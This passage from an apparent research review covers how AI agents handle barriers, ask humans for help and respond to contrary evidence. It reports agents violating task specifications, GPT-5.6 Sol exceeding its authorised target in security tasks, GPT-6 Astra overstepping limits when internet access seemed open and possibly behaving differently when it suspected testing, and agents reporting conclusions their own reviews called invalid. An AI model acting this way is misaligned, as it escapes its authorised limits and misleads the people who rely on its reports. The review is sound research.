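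Some agents handed over too soon. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra's repair success on temporary faults fell from 143 of 204 tasks (70.1 percent) to 130 (63.7 percent). In nine of the runs with the tool, Terra gave up prematurely, without any repair, although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls.

This harm was small overall. Across all eight models, only ten of the 1,632 runs with temporary faults ended this way, and the fall in Terra's success wasn't statistically significant at the strict threshold Chen and colleagues used. But most of the faults they chose need something other than a retry. If nearly all the faults at a real workplace were temporary, the same tendency could do more harm than good.

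Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with tests that contradicted the task description. GPT-5 violated the description on 54 percent of tasks, but on 9 percent when it could flag a task for a person. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Reminders for agents that don't ask

Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the hand-off tool. It usually submitted its work as unverified, which was honest but didn't get anyone to remove the barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor that tracks the agent's errors and attempted fixes. When these form a recognisable pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions, the monitor gives the agent a short reminder and a partly completed ticket. The agent can still decide to continue.

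The monitor was tested on 102 tasks that hadn't been used to design it. After a hand-off was accepted, a script removed the fault and the agent resumed work with the steps it had left out of 80.

| Outcome for Qwen3-Coder 30B | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over at a persistent barrier | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Completed the repair after a persistent barrier | 7.6% | 21.8% |
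| Completed the repair when there was no fault | 50.3% | 49.0% |

The increase in completed repairs is about what one would expect from the extra hand-offs, since the model repairs roughly half of the unbroken tasks and half of 42.5 percent is about 21 percent. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from runs in which the agent still didn't ask for help. The result suggests that gathering scattered evidence into one message helps, though the monitor also made asking easier by filling in part of the ticket. The monitor worked with one model and with faults whose patterns the researchers knew how to describe.

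Even a well-timed hand-off may leave the next person with too little information. A model rated 3,149 of the tickets and judged that 74.1 percent gave enough information to act on immediately. Almost all of them identified the barrier and the help required, but 35.7 percent left out some of what the agent had already done or tested. (The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, whose own tickets received the highest rating. It didn't know which model had written which ticket, but it may still have preferred its own style.)

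### When asking is worth the interruption

A hand-off also takes up a person's time, so agents need to ask selectively. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures this with two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap in its instructions. *Recall* is the share of those gaps that its questions resolve. The final score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

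Suppose the instructions have four gaps. If an agent asks ten questions, and the five relevant ones resolve three gaps, it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and a score of 0.6. If it resolves all four gaps but asks 40 questions, only four of them relevant, its score falls to 0.18. An agent that never asks resolves no gaps and scores zero.

This formula treats an irrelevant question as equally harmful in every task, but in practice the harm depends on how bad an error would be. If a person's review carries a penalty of 2 and a wrong decision carries a penalty of 10, an agent should ask whenever it estimates that its chance of being wrong is above 20 percent. If the penalty for a wrong decision is only 4, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

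*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models start with different thresholds for asking. Those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and within a model family, size didn't predict willingness to ask. Telling the models how bad each mistake would be and giving them more time to reason brought their decisions close to the best possible. Further training on such decisions worked even better, including on subjects outside the training examples. However, the tasks were predictions with two possible answers and known consequences, which is much simpler than deciding whether to keep repairing a program.

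*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep updating its estimate of its chance of success and ask a stronger model for help when asking has a higher expected value than continuing alone. This is close to the rule for repeated failures, with asking as the alternative to another try. The method fails if the estimates are badly calibrated, meaning that events the agent considers 80 percent likely don't happen about 80 percent of the time. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the paper leaves open whether current models' signals of uncertainty are reliable enough.

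Instructions to think before acting can also help. Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause before each step and consider whether to continue. Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4 to 44.4 percent. But some agents wrote down a good reason to stop and still carried on. The experiment also had no matching tasks that agents should have carried out, so it can't show whether the instruction made them refuse reasonable requests too.

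### Results for newer models

At least one newer model still often violates the task description when a task is impossible. Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 81 percent of their contradictory software tasks, a higher rate than GPT-5's on either of Zhong and colleagues' sets. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the behaviour has become more common.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible computer-security task and could make progress by attacking a system it is not authorised to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did.

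Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in this experiment Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the task was impossible on purpose. The card also reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which earlier attempts at a simulated task had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra exceeded the task's limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

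An agent can stay within its authorised limits and still fail to stop in time. It could respect every restriction in ImpasseBench, for example, yet spend 70 steps trying to edit a file it has no permission to change. That run would pass OpenAI's test, but Chen and colleagues would count it as over-persistence.

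## What transcripts of longer work show about unexpected and contrary findings

In longer work, evidence against an agent's plan often arrives without the error message that a broken tool usually produces. An agent analysing a chemical sample, for example, may add a reagent, see no reaction, and have to work out that this contradicts what it believed about the sample. Researchers have studied such cases by reading agents' transcripts, which record each action, its result and often the agent's reasoning.

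### Evidence that changes nothing

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight domains. Some tasks mainly involve following a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. In others, the agent has to find something hidden, such as which ions are in a solution or how a network of resistors is wired.

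For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in which the agent formed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, tested a prediction, made a judgement, updated a belief or committed to a hypothesis. It also linked the steps that depended on one another. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as ignored evidence, where an agent measured something and carried on without using the result.

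| What the transcript contains | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent gathered and then ignored | 68% |
| No update of any belief | 71% |
| A claim that the agent never tested | 53% |
| A belief that the agent revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures describe whole transcripts, so they are a poor guide to how agents handle any single result. An agent that gathers ten results and overlooks each one 11 percent of the time will overlook at least one in 69 percent of its runs. The 26 percent is a share of all transcripts, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was correct and no evidence called for revising it.

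Agents ignored evidence most often (82 percent) in the tasks with a known procedure, which are also the tasks they did best. A routine reading that confirms what the agent expected may need no response. But the rate was still 60 percent in the tasks where the agent had to find something hidden, where ignoring a result can easily lead to the wrong answer.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 transcripts they agreed with human experts 95.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. However, if an agent took account of a result but didn't write that down, it would look as if it had ignored the result. The findings are also limited to agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which date from 2024 and 2025.

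The researchers also started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run. With known procedures, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. In three of the harder domains, including identifying ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, so a bad start doesn't explain most of their failures there.

### Solutions left in plain sight

When an agent ignores a measurement, the measurement may have been unimportant. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) avoided this doubt by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. For command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and payments, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete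 solution to this task".

| Tasks | Model | Runs in which it saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |

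A third model, which the researchers had trained further on command-line tasks, opened the solution in 50.3 percent of its Terminal-Bench runs and 6.3 percent of its AppWorld runs.

Agents might leave a solution unused because they suspect a trap or think using it would be cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the solution. The review found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and on every benchmark fewer than 5 percent of the agents that did not use the solution said they preferred their own approach. On the software repairs, more than 96 percent never mentioned the solution.

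An agent's silence about the file is weak evidence, because a model trained not to cheat might skip the file without writing down why. But the Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found, so an agent that left this one unopened was disregarding its instructions. Renaming the file README.md made no difference, although agents routinely open files with that name. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, it opened the solution in 37 percent of runs, up from 11 percent. A reminder to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised this to 53 percent.

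Inattention therefore probably explains most of the Terminal-Bench result. The AppWorld result is harder to interpret, because longer reasoning barely helped there and the command's description left little doubt about what the command did.

Having more tools also made agents less likely to look at the solution. With a file editor, gpt-oss-120b completed more of the software repairs but opened the solution in only 11.3 percent of runs. Masicampo and Baumeister similarly found that people were more likely to miss other opportunities once they had a specific plan. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training to make agents use what they found, and none worked.

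Whether an agent should use such a solution is a separate question. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. It submitted an exact solution it found in the task's README file without reading the examples, and Fei and colleagues judged the run invalid. An agent that uses every answer it finds would do badly on this task, even though it would do very well in the planted-solution experiment.

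### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Fei and colleagues built 100 research tasks, mostly from recent scientific papers, and gave each one to eight agents, each a combination of a language model and the software that runs it. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review their own work. A run took 92 steps on average. Another agent examined all 800 runs, including the code and data files, for 45 kinds of failure.

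The most common failure occurred in 82.5 percent of runs. The agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review and reported its conclusion anyway.

In one run, the agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". The agent could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison in one line of code, but it did neither and left the 22.4 percent figure in the abstract.

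ImpasseBench did not establish whether agents that continue with a plan have understood the evidence against it. In the planted-solution runs, most agents seem not to have registered what they saw. In this run, the agent understood the flaw and stated it correctly, but treated the review as one more document to write. A reminder might help agents that fail to register the evidence, but it would do little for an agent that has already described the flaw itself.

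The 82.5 percent figure may be somewhat too high or too low. In a sample of 50 runs, the judging agent agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of failures that includes this one. The agents also had fixed limits on time and text, so some may have been unable to run another experiment, though they could still have removed the claim from the abstract.

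The models were newer than those in Ríos-García and colleagues' study. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, still averaged about 14 kinds of failure per run, compared with 18 for the worst. It invented results much less often than some others, but it shared most of their common failures.

### Dropping a plan without a refutation

Another of Fei and colleagues' cases is closer to premature abandonment. The agent had to recover hidden physical parameters in six problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. After four attempts, it beat the reference on four of the problems, but it scored −12.1 on another, which lowered its average to −2.03.

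The agent correctly identified this as the main problem. It made one more attempt, concluded that the data allowed no further progress, and switched to a problem where it was already ahead. That raised the average by 0.07, whereas reducing the large loss by a tenth would have raised it by 0.20. Earlier attempts had already cut the loss from 56.5 to 15.7 and then to 12.1, so one failure was weak evidence that no more progress was possible.

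Early stopping seems to be much rarer in these runs than unrepaired flaws. Of about 12,700 recorded failures, roughly 390 fall in a category that covers stopping early, making only local improvements and sticking to a failed approach, so that count includes both giving up too soon and persisting too long. Fei and colleagues also can't rule out that some agents stopped early because they were nearing a limit on time or text.

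In Vending-Bench (2025), a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, one agent misread a delivery delay as the failure of the business, treating an obstacle as a refutation of its goal. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the opposite error, in which the model fixated on impossible goals while playing Pokémon. Both cases are anecdotes about old models.

An agent can also depart from its plan without misreading any evidence. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent that plays interactive games using a language model and an ordinary program. The model proposes goals and experiments, and the program stores them, turns them into a plan and shows the model that plan when it acts. When Arjmandi removed the store, the agent went from never departing from the plan the program would have made to departing from it at essentially every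 step, although nothing in the game had counted against the plan.

This small experiment used one game with three runs per version, and one of the runs without the store produced no plan to compare. The agent without the store never saw the plan it supposedly abandoned, so the result shows only that it didn't follow the same plan unaided. Because no version of the agent completed a level, we can't tell whether keeping to the plan was worthwhile.

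Bratman's theory assumes that an agent will remember a plan it has settled on. An agent built on a language model may need a separate record of its plans, and someone has to decide what can remove a plan from it.

### Fixing what would count as a refutation

Several systems from 2026 try to make agents respond to contrary evidence by changing the procedure around the model. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to single actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent checks the amount and the guest list, and both look right. But one guest had cancelled by message, and the agent would discover this only if it looked for reasons the list might be wrong.

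Their method, BlackSwan, intervenes whenever an agent proposes an action that would change something:

1. The program holds the action back, and the agent states what the action should accomplish.
2. The agent lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each suspicion must concern some part of the action and be open to checking.
3. Only then does the agent look for evidence, using steps that change nothing. It must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle beforehand.
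4. If it confirms any suspicion, it drafts a different action. Otherwise, the original action goes ahead.

On AppWorld's harder tasks, the model Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 84.7 percent of the time with this method, compared with 69.8 percent for the best alternative. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the figures were 81.5 and 56.3 percent. One alternative looked for evidence in favour of an action.

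Oh and colleagues also varied the question that the agent asks and whether it has to commit to a list of things to check. These are the success rates without extended reasoning:

| What the agent asks | Writes its list before checking | Forms its list while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

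Looking for reasons against an action made almost no difference unless the agent wrote them down before it started checking. Oh and colleagues think this is because an agent that comes up with its doubts while checking tends to raise only those it expects to dismiss.

The method can also catch an agent about to finish too soon. It rejected 20.7 percent of the agents' proposals to finish in failed tasks, compared with 2.9 percent in successful ones.

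On three of the four models tested, the agent that did all this checking completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation. If the user's instructions are ambiguous, the agent may also raise the same doubt about one proposal after another. Oh and colleagues suggest that it then ask the user.

### Separating a surprise from a new principle

BlackSwan protects a single action, but an agent doing research also has to decide when a surprise should change its general beliefs. An unexpected measurement may reveal a new effect or only a faulty instrument, which is the Duhem problem again. The agent Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, describe measures surprise as

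s = |y − ŷ| / σ,

where y is the result, ŷ is the predicted result and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. A large s shows that something is wrong but not what.

Accepting a false principle is worse than missing a true one for a while, because it distorts every later experiment rather than only causing delay. If it is nine times as bad, the agent should change its principles only when it is at least 90 percent sure that the effect is real, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Li and colleagues use three checks rather than calculating this probability during a run. Each check that a surprising result passes allows the agent to do more with that result.

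| Check | What agreement rules out | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same measurement | A passing fault | Use the result to choose its next experiments |
| Measure the same thing through another channel | A fault in the original channel | Propose a new principle |
| Have an independent evaluator test new cases | An effect limited to the original setting | Accept the principle, if enough tests support it and none contradicts it |

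Li and colleagues describe surprises as steering the search immediately, but in their detailed procedure a surprising result must first survive the repeat.

They tested the agent on four design problems, such as finding biologically active molecules, with 24 evaluations per run. With each of three language models, the agent's best solutions averaged 7.5 to 11.8 percentage points higher in quality than those of the strongest rival. But with Qwen3-235B, nearly three quarters of the improvement over PiEvo, the agent they had built on, came from the molecule problem.

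The checks explain only part of the improvement, because the new agent also searches more widely than PiEvo. In a shorter test with eight evaluations, PiEvo scored 64.8 percent. Adding only the checks lowered this to 60.6 percent, adding only the wider search lowered it to 62.7 percent, and adding both raised it to 66.0 percent. When feedback is mostly sound, strict checks can slow an agent down for little benefit.

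The checks are more useful when feedback is unreliable. Li and colleagues planted corrupted results and exploitable flaws in the scoring. Versions of the agent without the checks accepted all of this false evidence, while the full agent accepted none of it and still found every real effect the researchers had planted.

On the ordinary problems, 4.8 percent of the agent's revisions were false. The rate rose to 34.5 percent without the tests on new cases, and to 45.8 percent when the agent treated a repeated measurement as independent evidence. Junior would be treating repeats as independent evidence if he pressed the button on one ticket machine five times and concluded that his card was bad.

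The agent also withdraws a principle, and everything it has built on that principle, after a single independent test contradicts it. In an experiment where the true relationship reversed partway through, the agent noticed at round 17, withdrew the old principle at round 18 and found the new best solution by round 23. But a rule this strict is risky when tests can be wrong, because the agent could give up true principles too early, the opposite of the failure that the transcripts mostly show. If a test wrongly contradicts a true principle one time in 20, the principle has only a 60 percent chance of passing ten tests.

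### Narrowing a rule before dropping it

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents give up a belief more gradually. The agent writes each belief as a claim that can prove false, in the form "under condition C, action A will produce result Y." A new claim doesn't influence the agent's plans until enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. The event that suggested the claim is never enough by itself.

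When a counterexample to a rule appears, the agent first limits the rule to situations where the remaining evidence supports it. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops using the rule but keeps the record, so later evidence can restore it. It fully retires the rule only after repeated counterexamples have left no support.

In one household simulation, an agent without learned rules was across the kitchen from the fridge, holding a mug it had to cool. It predicted that cooling would work, got the reply "Nothing happens" and did not recover before its 50 decisions ran out. The agent with learned rules had found out, while cooling bread and lettuce in earlier tasks, that it had to stand at the open fridge, so it walked over and finished the task in ten decisions.

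Across these household tasks, learned rules raised the success rate from 42.5 to 66.4 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8 to 76.1 percent with GPT-5.4. Part of the benefit comes from remembering earlier tasks. When all the agents had a memory of past actions, EvoBelief's lead over the best rival with GPT-5.4 fell from 14 percentage points to under 5.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could drop a rule that was no longer true. In a series of 40 small puzzles, the key that opened a door changed without announcement after the twentieth puzzle. Two versions also had rules that a language model wouldn't expect.

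| Version | Success without learned rules, before and after the change | Success with EvoBelief, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The player can lift the box only with the door shut and both hands empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| The player must unlock the door, then open it with empty hands | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |
| An easier version for comparison | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |

In the first version, EvoBelief did better after the change than before, partly because it had spent many of the early puzzles on experiments. When Wang and colleagues removed its ability to run experiments, the critical rules never gained enough support to be useful.

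The changed key calls for an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, but EvoBelief treats it like a rule that was always wrong. In both cases it collects counterexamples and looks for a replacement. This is simpler, but it gives the agent no reason to keep trusting whatever else it learned from the same source.

The simulations also return the same result every time the agent does the same thing. Wang and colleagues write that environments with randomness would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

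### Keeping rival explanations

An agent with only one explanation may keep repairing it because it has no alternative. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has its agent maintain several explanations at once. Each is a causal model, which specifies what influences what, any hidden causes, and the equations that connect them.

Before each experiment, the agent looks for the test on which the models disagree most and records what each one predicts. Afterwards, it describes the pattern that each model failed to explain and makes the smallest change that would explain it. It adds or removes causes only if adjusting numbers or equations isn't enough. It then checks the revised model against all the earlier experiments and rejects the revision if it contradicts them.

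A hidden cause added in this way may be real, like Neptune, or nonexistent, like Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. The next round offers some protection against a false cause, because the revised model has to make new predictions and can fail again.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.4, single runs succeeded 38.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for an ordinary agent. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 56.4 and 7.3 percent. The agent using the method also needed fewer experiments with both models. PiEvo, which Li and colleagues used as the starting point for their system, did about as badly in these worlds as the ordinary agent, so a method that helps in one kind of research may not help in another.

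### Changing the procedure or the model

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better software around a model can't repair the failures they found. In their analysis, the choice of software accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. Yet BlackSwan, EvoBelief and EvoSCM all produced large gains without changing the model.

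The likely reason is that Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two kinds of software, which differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions. Neither required the agent to write down a prediction or to respond in any particular way when a prediction failed. Their result is good evidence that routine choices of software matter little, but not that every procedure will fail.

The successful procedures had an advantage, however, because they ran in settings where the agent could clearly see whether an action had worked, such as whether a simulated door had opened. In 70 of Fei and colleagues' 100 tasks, the agent got no feedback from the environment on whether it was getting closer to a sound result.

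Fei and colleagues suggest that software could still deal with flaws an agent has already written down, by withholding the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They haven't tested this. They also point out that it wouldn't help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, because its files would contain nothing to contradict the first.
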